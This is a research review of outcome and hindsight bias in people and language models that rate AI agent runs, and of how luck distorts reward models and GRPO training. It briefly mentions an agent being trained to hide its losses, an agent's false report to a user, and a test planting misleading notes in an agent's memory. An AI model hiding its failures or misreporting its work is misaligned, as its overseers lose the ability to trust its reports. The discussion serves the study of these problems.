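Very little direct evidence exists on whether people who rate AI agents' runs show outcome bias. No known experiment gives human raters the same run with different endings, as Baron and Hershey did with operations and gambles. The closest studies measure how much people trust an AI adviser, or how they change their plans after losing a game in which AI systems advised them. Researchers have tested language models more directly, but mostly on probability estimates and choices between tools, and seldom on ratings of another agent's work.

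### People who work with AI advisers

Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, reanalysed two experiments in which people and a simulated robot searched places that might be dangerous. The robot entered each place first and recommended going in either with or without protective gear. The gear always protected people, and anyone who entered a dangerous place without it died in the game. The robot's mistakes followed a fixed script, so people with the same version of the robot received the same advice. Their results differed only because they chose differently when to follow it.

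People who made more correct choices rated the robot as more benevolent, for example by agreeing more strongly that it was concerned about their welfare. The analysis controlled for the version of the robot and how often each person had followed its advice. People whose share of correct choices was ten percentage points higher rated the robot about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale in one experiment (199 people) and 0.45 points higher in the other (159 people).

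The findings for other traits were less consistent. Ratings of the robot's integrity rose with correct choices in only one of the experiments. Ratings of its ability, which come closest to a judgement of decision quality, also rose in the larger set of answers. However, the statistical model that included people's choices did not fit reliably better than the one without them (p = 0.08). In the other experiment, only 78 people completed the questions about ability, too few to support a firm conclusion.

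The main weakness of this evidence is that good and bad results were not assigned at random. People who chose well may have paid closer attention to the robot's explanations and liked the robot better for that reason. Gurney and colleagues acknowledge that their finding is a correlation from a single kind of task.

Yang and colleagues measured trust after each piece of advice instead of at the end. Their 75 participants studied a series of pictures and then decided 40 times which of two pictures they had seen. Each time, they gave a first answer, received a suggestion from an automated aid, gave a final answer and learned whether it was right. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

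When the aid gave a wrong suggestion to someone whose first answer was right, trust fell by 5.0 points on average if the person ended up wrong and by 3.7 points if the person stayed with the right answer (d = 0.36). After a correct suggestion, whether the person ended up right made no reliable difference to trust. Among people whose first answer was wrong, trust rose by 1.9 points if they then got the answer right and by 1.6 points if they did not.

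Yang and colleagues call the larger fall outcome bias, since the aid was equally wrong in both cases. But a person who switched had given up a correct answer because of the aid, unlike one who stayed. The switches may also have happened on different pictures, where people were less sure. As in the robot study, the result depended partly on the user's own choice, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of luck.

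A bad result can also lead people to blame the wrong step. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people played a naval battle game with two AI advisers. One recommended how many of five aircraft to use for defence, and the other how many to use for attack. Players made as many as seven decisions per game and saw the final score at the end.

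Players who sent up defenders late and gradually tended to score higher, while the timing of the attack mattered less. After a good game, players who had attacked early usually did so again. After a bad game, they often switched to attacking late but left their defence unchanged, even though their defensive decisions affected the score most.

The players also rated their trust in each adviser after every game, but Parakh and Feigh analysed only how strategies changed, so the study can't show which adviser lost trust after a defeat. The comparison also relies on small counts, from 26 people who played six games each. Still, anyone who scores the steps of a long trajectory after reading how it ended has the same problem as these players. The rater can infer from a bad ending that some step may have been poor, but not which one, and may mark down a step that had little to do with the failure.

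### Hindsight in language models

A model that judges an agent's run could show hindsight bias, outcome bias or both. The earliest evidence concerns legal responsibility. Almeida and colleagues (2024) gave Kneer and Skoczeń's questions to four language models, including GPT-4. Nakayashiki reports in *Lessons from Luck* (2026) that the models showed much larger hindsight effects than people did.

How much larger the effect is in models than in people depends partly on the unit of measurement. Language models tend to give nearly the same answer every time. In another of the 2024 experiments, the models' ratings of blame for a harmful act had an average standard deviation of 0.30, compared with 1.32 for people. If both groups' ratings shifted by the same number of points, Cohen's d, which divides the shift by the standard deviation, would be more than four times as large for the models. These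 models are several generations old, and newer ones may behave differently.

In a study of doctors' records, Matsuura and colleagues (2026) found that language models' judgements shifted when the models saw a patient's complete timeline, in a way that fits hindsight. Not every such shift is an error, because a later event can be fair evidence about a patient's earlier condition.

Hindsight can also enter through the case description, before any judge reads it. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) compares how models diagnose patients from the text that benchmarks supply and from a structured record of what was known when the patient arrived. Models found the diagnosis much more easily from the benchmark text. Part of this gap may exist because prose is easier to use than a structured record, so the gap is an upper limit on the effect of hindsight.

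Deleting the names of diagnoses only slightly reduced a simple text classifier's performance, so other wording in the summaries also pointed to the answer. The study concludes that hindsight in the text raises all agents' scores more than it changes their order. Cutting the last line of a log may therefore not be enough to keep the result from raters. If someone wrote the summary of a run after it finished, the choice of details may reveal how it ended.

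Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested current models on 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible consequences. The models estimated how likely a consequence was without knowing what had happened. In separate sessions, they were told that the consequence had happened and estimated how likely it had been beforehand. Some of the requests that revealed the result also included an instruction to set it aside and predict from the situation alone.

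With the instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at a low and a high reasoning setting gave lower estimates than they had without knowing the result. In the statistical analysis, the lower bound on the average drop ranged from 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points across these four set-ups. This is the opposite of hindsight bias. By contrast, when Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the result, their estimates were still too high.

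Leaving the instruction out raised the estimates by 3.9 points for Sonnet 5.5 and by 0.9 for Gemini at the high setting. Given the drops above, this implies that Gemini's average estimate was still below its foresight estimate and that Sonnet's was at most about two points above. Among Fischhoff's readers, knowing the outcome raised estimates by 10.8 points on average. In this task, current models show little hindsight bias even without a warning.

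For one model, the answer format had a larger effect than the instruction. When Jhang asked Gemini at the high setting for five weighted estimates instead of one, the shift after learning the result rose by 4.5 points. A developer who tests a judge with one answer format can't assume the finding holds for another.

An instruction to ignore the result could therefore make a model judge overcorrect. The judge would underestimate how likely the result was, and so be too lenient on an agent that failed or give too little credit to a sound decision that succeeded. The errors Jhang measured are small, though, and are in probability estimates. Baron and Hershey's participants let the result affect their ratings even when they knew the odds, and Jhang's experiment does not test whether models do the same.

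### Lessons written after bad luck

After a run, some AI agents write a lesson, store it, and read it before the next similar task. If the run failed by chance, the agent could learn a general rule from an accident. The most detailed test of how luck affects AI agents examined these lessons. Nakayashiki ran it on 11 models in October 2026 and published the design and planned analysis before collecting the data.

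The study used 256 invented tasks, such as exporting data or sending invoices. An agent could do each task with either of two tools, and a log recorded how often each tool had worked over its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. In one sample task, the better tool had worked in 202 of 240 runs (84.2%) and the worse one in 145 (60.4%). One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate only to 83.8%, which is no reason to switch to the worse one.

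In each task, a scripted agent had just made a good decision by using the better tool or a bad one by using the worse tool. Nakayashiki assigned the result, either a success or a temporary error such as a briefly unavailable server. The model under test then wrote a lesson from that run. It followed the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published memory system with one instruction for successful runs and another for failed ones.

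A new session of the same model then read the log, the result of the previous run, and one stored note. It named the tool it would use first in the next run. The note was either the lesson from the previous run, a lesson the model had written about the same decision with the opposite result, or an irrelevant fact about the task. The table gives the share of answers that named the worse tool, averaged over the 11 models.

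| Previous run | Lesson from that run | Lesson from the opposite result | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool, failed by chance | 11.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Better tool, succeeded | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Worse tool, succeeded by luck | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Worse tool, failed | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The models went wrong when they knew that the better tool had just failed and also read a lesson drawn from that failure. Models that knew about the failure but read an irrelevant note kept the better tool in all but 0.4% of cases. When the previous run had succeeded, models that read a lesson from a failure chose the worse tool in only 0.2% of cases. The lesson's advice may have caused the errors, or just the second mention of the failure. No note in the study repeated the failure without drawing a lesson, so the data can't separate the two explanations.

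Some switches may have been reasonable. Only half of the logs included a statement that failures were independent, one-off events. Without that statement, a reader had some reason to avoid a tool that had failed, because it might still be faulty. In those tasks, the lesson made readers about 18 percentage points more likely to choose the worse tool, compared with only about 4 points when the statement was included. The smaller figure is the safer measure of plain error. Even in the tasks without the statement, however, the lesson gave readers no new facts about the tools.

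### Differences between models and between instructions

The effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after the better one had been used, whether they read a lesson from that run or an irrelevant note. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed increases of 4.7 and 3.1 points, but these did not pass all of the planned tests. Most of the average effect came from the other six models.

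Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. One added three sentences telling the writer to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound. This reduced the average from 11.6% to 7.5%. The other used the same instruction after successes and failures and let the writer say that nothing needed to change, which reduced it to 3.1%. For the six models most affected, the worse tool's share after a chance failure was:

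| Model | Original instructions | Same instruction for both results | Note on decision quality | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 6.6% | 33.1% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 3.1% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 18.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0.4% | 10.5% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 6.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

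Neither change worked for every model, and neither made a reliable difference for Mistral Large 4. The single instruction did better on average, but it differs from the original both in treating the two results alike and in offering the option to change nothing, so either difference may explain the improvement. Nakayashiki also tested the changes only on temporary errors. An instruction that stops a model from learning too much from bad luck might also stop it from detecting that a tool has really broken.

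One possible cause is the original instruction for failed runs. A model that follows it has to work out why the run failed and how to prevent another failure, which discourages the answer that the decision was right and the tool failed by chance. Some models still gave that answer, including Claude Opus 5.5, which wrote in one lesson that "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)".

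Readers may have misapplied other lessons. In three examples that Nakayashiki prints, the lesson recommended switching tools after an error within a run. That can be sensible advice for recovering from the error, but the reader applied it to the first choice in the next run. The design doesn't separate the effect of writers drawing bad rules from that of readers misapplying reasonable ones.

Lucky successes had almost no effect on which tool the models chose next. After the worse tool succeeded, they chose it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. DeepSeek V4 Pro was a partial exception, choosing it in 8 of 256 tasks with the lesson and in none without it. By contrast, people who imagined living below a dam in Mowen's study failed to penalise a bad decision when the rain stopped.

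The two findings are hard to compare. Mowen's participants rated a decision, while the models chose between tools whose success rates they could see, which made the right answer obvious. The scripted runs also differed in more than luck and quality, because the agent explained its choice of the better tool but not of the worse one. A model that reads a success story without the log might well copy a lucky mistake.

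As a check, Nakayashiki also included a note that simply ordered the model to use the worse tool on every run. Kimi K3 obeyed it in none of 1,024 answers and Grok 4.7 in four, yet both models followed misleading lessons more than a tenth of the time. A developer who tested an agent's memory only by planting bad orders would have missed the problem in these two models.

The experiment measured what a model does next, whereas outcome bias concerns how someone rates a decision already made. The two are still closely related, because a lesson that the agent should use the other tool amounts to judging its earlier choice wrong.

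### Other faults of model judges

Researchers have identified many biases in language models that judge other models' answers, but outcome bias is not usually among them. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) uses a list of twelve, which includes favouring longer answers, answers with fake citations and answers that most people supposedly prefer. The closest to outcome bias is "fallacy oversight", in which a judge ignores faulty reasoning because the final answer is correct. A test for outcome bias has to change the result and keep the reasoning the same, which is the reverse of a test for fallacy oversight.

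A judge also has to know the result to be biased by it, and many model judges don't know it. In Mohammadi's study of refund runs, one judge read only the request and the agent's final reply. Some faults led to a wrong refund, while others broke the procedure but left the customer with the right result. When the fault did not change the reply, the judge flagged 73% of the runs with a wrong result and 43% of those with a right one.

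The judge could not see whether the result was right, so outcome bias cannot explain these figures. It flagged runs more often for some kinds of request than for others, and wrong results were more common among those requests. When Mohammadi compared each faulty run with the faultless run it came from, the judge flagged both equally often. A developer who compares the average scores of successful and failed runs can easily mistake such a difference for strong outcome bias.

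Mohammadi's step-by-step judge caught these faults partly because of the question it was asked. Its flag rate was 100 percentage points higher on the faulty runs than on the faultless ones, but the gap was only 69 points when the same model saw every step and was asked to judge only the reply. A smaller model told to check each step flagged nearly all of the faulty runs but also all 100 faultless ones, so its verdicts didn't help tell them apart.

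Other judges accept failures that they could in principle detect. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) applied several kinds of scoring to customer-service agents on the tau2-bench benchmark. A judge built on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, passed 92.3% of the runs that the benchmark's own scoring had failed. It also passed all 11 runs in which human labelers confirmed that the agent had committed to an action too early. A judge that overlooks most failures may be poor and still show no outcome bias, because an unlucky ending can hardly lower its scores.

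Judges also overlook some agents' failures more often than others', and better agents' failures seem to be more convincing. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested 15 automatic evaluators on runs that human experts had labelled. On the same tasks, every evaluator accepted failed runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet more often than other agents' failed runs, by 5.0 percentage points on average, and accepted failed runs by the weaker Llama 3.3 less often, by 6.7 points.

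The evaluators also accepted more failures on easier tasks. Those built on language models passed 12.4% of failed runs when no other agent had solved the task, but 23% to 26% when at least one had. The expert labels contain errors too, since two experts agreed on only 89.3% of the runs they both labelled. Comparing ordinary successful and failed runs is therefore a poor way to measure outcome bias, because the two groups differ in agent, task and quality of work as well as in luck.

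### The ending-swap test

Teams that collect ratings can avoid these problems by showing matched raters the same trajectory with only the ending changed. For the risky database command, the team would cut the log just after the agent issues it and write two endings, one with a collision and one without. It would then randomly assign each rater one version and ask how good the agent's decision was. If the groups' average scores differ by more than chance would explain, the ending must have caused the difference.

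The log has to include everything the agent knew, and the odds of a collision if anyone has recorded them. Otherwise the outcome may be fair evidence of something the rater can't see. The team should also remove whatever the agent did afterwards, because a skilful recovery or a false report to the user is a separate decision and should get its own rating.

The two endings should be equally long and equally plain, for instance "412 records lost" and "412 records updated", because tone alone can sway automatic judges. Lukassen and colleagues tested models that choose between two answers without writing any text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

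A third group that rates the decision without seeing any ending would be useful, and the 2023 replication lacked one. Asking raters how much damage the run did shows whether they noticed the ending, and asking this after they rate the decision avoids drawing their attention to the ending first. The team can use the same setup to try out the remedies that Kneer and Skoczeń tested on people.

The number of raters depends on how small an effect the team wants to be able to find. For two groups of equal size, an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size d at the usual 5% significance level requires about

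n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

raters in each group. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% chance.

| True effect (Cohen's d) | Raters needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.77 | about 27 |
| 0.5 | about 63 |
| 0.4 | about 98 |
| 0.2 | about 390 |

The effect size of 0.77 comes from the 2023 replication's results for decisions made by patients. The effect may be smaller for agents' runs, because the bypass story was a few sentences long and the result was one of its main facts, whereas a log can run to hundreds of lines. The students in Barcelona who read the same story showed an effect of 0.4 to 0.5, so it is more cautious to plan for 60 to 100 raters per group.

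A small test that finds no outcome bias is only weak evidence that there is none. With 27 raters per group, the margin of error on d is about ±0.5, so an estimate of zero would still be compatible with an effect as large as the one in Barcelona. With 390 per group, the margin is about ±0.14.

Few teams have hundreds of raters, but each rater can score many different runs. The team would show each rater a good ending for half of the runs and a bad one for the other half, and never show anyone both versions of the same run. The analysis then has to account for how strict each rater is and how good each run is. Using many runs also helps keep an unusual case from distorting the result, since the effect varied widely between cases in Baron and Hershey's first experiment.

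Model judges are easier to test than people. The same model can score both versions of a run in separate sessions, without access to its first score, whereas the 1988 students remembered theirs. The team needs many different runs, because scoring one run a thousand times shows only how the model treats that run. It needs about 7.8 / d² runs, where d is the average difference between the two scores divided by the standard deviation of those differences. For d = 0.2, that is roughly 200 runs.

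Models can also change their verdict when the prompt stays the same. Lukassen and colleagues correct for this by sending the original prompt twice and subtracting the share of verdicts that differ between the two runs. Suppose a judge gives each agent run a pass or a fail. If swapping the ending changes 12 verdicts in 100, and repeating the original prompt changes 5, the ending accounts for about 7. The team should then check the direction of those changes, since a judge with outcome bias would pass the lucky version and fail the unlucky one.

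## Whether luck averages out when an AI system is trained on ratings

Suppose an ending-swap test shows that a company's raters mark agents down for bad luck. The company might reply that this hardly matters for training, because developers train an agent on thousands of runs, and a decision that was unlucky in one run will be lucky in another. If the luck cancels out, the better decision still gets the higher average score.

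A line of algebra supports this reply. Let Q be a decision's quality, measured by the value one would expect it to produce given what the agent knew. Let L be luck, the amount by which the actual result was better or worse than that. The result is then worth Q + L. A rater who gives weight w to the result and 1 − w to the quality of the decision arrives at

score = (1 − w) × Q + w × (Q + L) = Q + w × L.

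For any given decision, L averages zero over many runs, so the average score is Q. This is true for every w, even when w is 1 and the rater looks only at the result. Outcome bias makes each score less reliable, but it doesn't change which decision scores higher on average.

### A check that is worth its cost

In the original database example, the agents had no way to check for a collision. Suppose the company now gives them a tool that checks whether other programs are using the table and waits until none are. The delay reduces value by one unit, but the tool cuts the chance of losing records from 10% to 5%. Losing the records reduces value by 100 units.

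| Decision | Chance of a loss | Value without a loss | Value with a loss | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check first | 5% | −1 | −101 | −6 |
| Skip the check | 10% | 0 | −100 | −10 |

Checking is better by 4 units on average, but a single run reveals almost nothing about this, because most runs of both kinds end without a loss. If raters score only the result, the variance of the scores is 475 for checked runs and 900 for unchecked ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about

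(1.96 + 0.84)² × (475 + 900) / 4² ≈ 670

runs of each decision. If raters give the result only half the weight, the noise is half as large and about 170 runs are enough. In this example, outcome bias costs the company data but doesn't teach the agent the wrong decision.

### What the argument assumes

The number of runs needed rises steeply when losses are rarer and larger. Suppose a collision would destroy the whole database, a loss of 10,000 units, and checking cuts the chance of this from 0.1% to 0.05%. The average values are still −6 and −10, but the developer now needs about 73,000 runs of each decision.

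The scores also have to be proportional to value, which is difficult on a short scale. A rater might give 8 out of 10 to a run that ends well and 2 to one that loses records, and take off half a point for the time spent checking. Runs with the check then average 8 − 0.5 − 0.05 × 6 = 7.2 points, and runs without it average 8 − 0.1 × 6 = 7.4. More runs won't correct this, because the rater has treated the check as a twelfth as bad as a loss, when it is really a hundredth as bad.

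Raters must also find out about the losses. If they score each run before anyone has noticed that the records are missing, and so learn of only one loss in ten, checking averages −1.5 units and skipping averages −1. Skipping scores higher whenever raters learn of fewer than one loss in five. Training would also reward an agent for hiding its losses. Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA in response to this kind of manipulation.

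Finally, luck averages out only if no hidden factor affects both the decision and the luck, as injuries did in Schulte and Poupart's example of the coach. An agent that learns from its own runs should avoid this problem, but one that learns from someone else's runs might not.

Suppose the database agent learns from the company's engineers, who check only at busy hours. At those hours, a command has an 18% chance of causing a loss without the check and a 9% chance with it. At quiet hours, when the engineers skip the check, the chance is 2%. The checked runs average a score of −10 and the unchecked ones −2. If the logs don't record how busy the table was, an agent trained on these scores would learn to skip the check at all hours.

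### Choosing between two runs

Many developers ask raters to pick the better of two runs instead of scoring each one. Suppose every comparison contains one checked run and one unchecked run, and the rater chooses based on the results.

| What happened | Chance | Value of the checked run minus the unchecked run |
|---|---|---|
| Only the unchecked run lost records | 9.5% | +99 |
| Only the checked run lost records | 4.5% | −101 |
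| Both lost records or neither did | 86% | −1 |

Averaging the differences in value gives the right answer, since 0.095 × 99 − 0.045 × 101 − 0.86 × 1 = 4. But a choice shows only which run won. Winning because the check saved the records counts the same as winning by finishing a little sooner.

The result therefore depends on what raters do with the 86% of comparisons where both runs had the same outcome. If they split these evenly, the checked run wins 52.5% of all comparisons. That is the right ranking, but a developer would need about 3,100 comparisons to detect it. If raters can call them ties and the developer discards the ties, the checked run wins 68% of the remaining comparisons, and the developer would need only about 420 comparisons, including the discarded ones.

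If raters give ties to the quicker run, the unchecked run wins 90.5% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices without seeing the endings would score skipping the check 2.25 points above checking. More comparisons would make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking. Yet the raters judged the results correctly in every comparison, because the quicker run did turn out slightly better whenever the endings matched.

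Raters could compare batches of runs instead. If they compared 100 checked runs with 100 unchecked ones, the checked batch would have the better total about six times in seven.

### Luck that the reward model cannot see

This reversal is an example of a more general problem that Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call hidden context in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Hidden context is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's income when the question is whether a chatbot should mention student grants. Luck is hidden context if the rater sees how a run ended but the reward model's input doesn't include the ending.

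Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the usual way of fitting a reward model to pairwise choices ranks each option by its Borda count, which is its average chance of being chosen over another option. Least-squares regression on numerical scores recovers each option's average value instead. The two rankings agree if the hidden factor adds the same pattern of noise to every option. The database example doesn't meet this condition, because the check changes how likely a loss is. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from choices alone, even with unlimited data.

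They showed the difference in a simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was always worth its own number. An option at 0.8 or above was equally likely to be worth twice its number or nothing, so its average value was also its number. The scores learned from pairwise choices closely followed the Borda count, which ranks option 1, the option with the highest average value, level with a safe option worth 0.45.

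Pairwise choices undervalue a good gamble in this simulation and a precaution in the database example. In both cases they give too little weight to rare or extreme results.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that can alert developers to hidden context by estimating a range of values for each option. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged how helpful a chatbot's responses were and others had judged how harmless they were. The responses themselves explained 89% and 77% of the variation in estimated value when the two kinds of rating were kept separate, but only 53% when they were mixed.

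They also used the model cautiously, scoring each response at the bottom 1% of its range. In a test with prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, this version preferred the harmful response 13% of the time, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. The same rule wouldn't help with the database, because the worst 1% of results includes a loss for both decisions, and the checked run is then one unit worse.

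### Preferences about outcomes and preferences about decisions

A reward model whose input includes the ending can give lucky and unlucky runs different scores, and training can then average over those scores. Whether this works depends on what raters base their choices on. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that developers usually assume people prefer whichever run collected more total reward. Under this assumption, a rater would prefer a run in which someone bought a winning lottery ticket, even though buying the ticket was a poor decision.

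Knox and colleagues propose that people instead choose the run with less regret. For each step,

regret = expected value of the best available action − expected value of the action taken,

and the regret of a run is the sum over its steps. In the database example, regret is 0 for checking and 4 for skipping the check, however the run ends. Total reward can be 0, −1, −100 or −101, depending on both the decision and the luck.

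They prove that if raters always choose the run with more total reward, their choices may not contain enough information to identify the best action. Suppose a safe option gives a reward of 0, while a risky one is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. On average, the risky option is better if the prize is 11, and the safe one is better if it is 9. With either prize, a rater who judges by results prefers winning to the safe option and the safe option to losing. The choices are the same in both cases, so they can't show which option is better on average.

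The database example has the same problem. If a loss did only 10 units of harm, raters would still rank the four endings in the same order, but skipping the check would be the better decision. Inconsistent raters would provide more information, because people contradict themselves less often when the difference is large. How often they chose each ending could then show how much worse a loss is. Choices based on regret identify the best action even when raters are perfectly consistent.

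Knox and colleagues tested which assumption fits people better by having 50 people compare short routes on a grid, along which a delivery van gained or lost points. Regret predicted their 1,812 choices better than total reward did, with an average error of 0.57 compared with 0.62. Guessing gives an error of 0.69.

Nothing in the game was random, so this experiment can't show whether people ignore luck. In such a game, a route's regret depends on the points it collected and how good a position it left the van in. The finding shows that people consider both the points a route has collected and where it leads.

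*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the opposite mistake, which developers might also make: treating choices based on regret as if they were based on total reward. This would do no harm in the database example, because the agent would learn a score of 0 for checking and −4 for skipping, and would still check.

### Teaching raters which preference to express

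If people can judge by either standard, developers might be able to choose which one people use. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with similar games in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Some experiments displayed each route's total reward or regret, some taught people to calculate it, and some changed only the question. The table shows whether people's choices moved reliably towards the intended standard, compared with a control group.

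| What the researchers changed | People per group | Towards total reward | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the figure for each route | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught them in one game, then tested them in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people out before they reached the second game. There was also less room for improvement in that game, where even untrained people's choices fitted regret better than trained people's choices fitted total reward.

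In the only further experiment that included luck, the researchers added tunnels that moved the van to another tunnel at random, so that a poor decision could end well. The choices of ten people asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" were not reliably closer to regret than those of ten people asked only which path they preferred. A third question, which path people would prefer to start with, was meant to direct attention to results but reliably moved choices towards regret.

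Each group had only ten people, so this unexpected finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. So far, there is little evidence that asking raters about decision quality is enough to make them disregard luck. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting both kinds of preference, because one shows that winning the lottery is better than losing and the other shows that buying a ticket is a poor decision.

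### Algorithms that discard the size of a score

Even exact numerical scores can lose their advantage during training. Like SeekJudge, the widely used algorithm Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) takes the scores for a group of attempts, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) notes that if a group has only two attempts, the division preserves only which one scored higher. A difference of one unit then has the same effect as a difference of 100.

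Suppose one run of the database job checks first and the other doesn't, and each run's score equals the value of its result. The unchecked run scores higher in 90.5% of such pairs, so training favours skipping the check, as it did when raters gave ties to the quicker run.

A larger group doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In a group of four checked and four unchecked runs, there is a 53% chance that no run loses any records. The scores then differ only by the one unit deducted for checking, and dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies that difference. As a result, the deduction changes the agent's behaviour more than a loss does in a group where a single unchecked run fails. Averaged over all groups with this four-and-four split, the training still favours skipping the check.

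Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that the division also distorts learning about random events. They trained models to estimate the probability of an event, and rewarded each answer more the higher the probability it had given to the actual outcome. In a simulation, the model trained with GRPO gave the lowest probability it could (1%) to every event with a true probability below 50%, and the highest (99%) to every event with a true probability above 50%. Its estimates were off by 24 percentage points on average. Without the division, the error was below one point.

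They found the same pattern when a language model predicted the results of real gene experiments, with average errors of 29 points with the division and about 4 without it. The division causes overconfidence by shrinking the penalty for it. Once most of a model's answers lean towards an event, their scores differ more when the event doesn't happen, so GRPO divides those scores by a larger number.

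Developers can avoid this distortion by leaving out the division. In the database example, subtracting the average without dividing preserves the 4-unit advantage of checking. *AlphaBet* (2026), a method for training agents to forecast events, also leaves out the division, and its analysis shows that the distortion can also make forecasts too cautious or shift probability from one answer to another.

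### Sound steps in failed runs

A long run contains many decisions, and luck or error at one step changes the score every other step receives. Researchers call the task of working out which steps deserve credit or blame "credit assignment". In *RELACE*, Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026) note that a single score for a whole run doesn't show where an error occurred.

Averaging can still work, because a sound step occurs in successful runs as well as failed ones, but it takes more data. Suppose each run contains ten commands like the risky one, and the agent skips the check on nine of them. A developer who has only whole-run scores needs about 8,600 runs of each kind, instead of 670, to learn whether checking the tenth is worthwhile, because luck on the other nine also affects the scores. Rating each step separately would avoid this, if raters can judge the steps.

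Starting several runs from the same point also removes some of the noise, because everything before that point is identical in all of them. Chakrabarti and Indurthi describe a method called GiGPO that searches runs the agent has already made for moments when it faced the same situation, then compares the results that followed each action. Those results still include later luck and mistakes, so a rare action that happened to precede a success can receive far too high a score. Another method, ECPO, gives less weight to actions with few examples.

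Repeated runs help only if chance events can occur in them as they would in real use. If the company tests the command on a copy of the database that no other program writes to, no collision can happen, and the check will look like a waste of time. Even after 100 realistic replays of each decision, the standard error of the estimated difference would be about 3.7 units, nearly as large as the true difference of 4. A developer who already knows the odds needs no replays and can score every checked run at −6 and every unchecked one at −10.

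### Using the ending to weight the steps

RELACE, a method published in October 2026, is meant to identify which steps mattered to a result without doing extra runs. After a run, the model that chose the actions calculates how probable each one was in its original context, then recalculates with the final observation added to the prompt. An action gets more weight if the final observation makes it more probable, and RELACE multiplies the run's final reward by this weight. It then compares the weighted rewards of actions taken in the same situation and adds the comparison to the score for the whole run.

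With RELACE, a small language model completed 96.4% of the simulated household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 90.9% for GiGPO. In WebShop, a shopping simulation, it succeeded 79.4% of the time, compared with 73.8% for GiGPO. Chakrabarti and Indurthi took the GiGPO figures from another paper. A third method, GraphGPO, reached 78.7% in WebShop, which is too close to RELACE's result to show a difference.

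These gains don't show that RELACE protects sound steps from bad luck, and two parts of its design suggest it often won't. If a failed run earns a reward of zero, every step in it also gets a reward of zero, whatever its weight. RELACE also removes negative comparisons from successful runs so that noise doesn't discourage useful steps, but this equally protects reckless steps in lucky runs.

Chakrabarti and Indurthi say that the weights measure how relevant a step is to the result, not whether the step caused it. The calculation resembles the judgments of Fischhoff's readers, who considered different facts relevant depending on the ending they were told. A step may seem important only because the model has information about what happened next.

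### Giving surprising runs more weight

Zhang, Peng and colleagues object in *Prospective Hindsight* (October 2026) that ordinary training treats a confident success and a lucky guess alike. In their method, before the evaluator scores an action, the model predicts whether it will succeed or answers that it is uncertain. If the model predicts success or failure and is wrong, the run counts double in training at the standard setting.

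Prospective Hindsight made models better at judging their own work. Near the end of training, 34% of the answers to science questions that the ordinary model expected to be right were wrong. With Prospective Hindsight, the figure was between 21% and 25%, depending on how much extra weight surprising runs received. Giving extra weight to randomly chosen runs left it at 33%, so the choice of runs mattered. Prospective Hindsight also raised average accuracy from 63.0% to between 64.0% and 65.8%.

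A prediction can be wrong because the agent lacked information or because of pure chance. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the two in their theory, but the method doubles the weight in both cases. This can reverse a correct ranking. Suppose action A succeeds 60% of the time and action B 45% of the time, and the agent tries them equally often. It correctly predicts that A will probably succeed and B will probably fail. A success earns 1 and a failure 0, so the average reward is 0.525. Without extra weight, the average update is

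A: 0.6 × 0.475 − 0.4 × 0.525 = +0.075

B: 0.45 × 0.475 − 0.55 × 0.525 = −0.075,

and the agent learns to prefer A. If A's failures and B's successes count double, the average update becomes

A: 0.6 × 0.475 − 2 × 0.4 × 0.525 = −0.135

B: 2 × 0.45 × 0.475 − 0.55 × 0.525 = +0.139,

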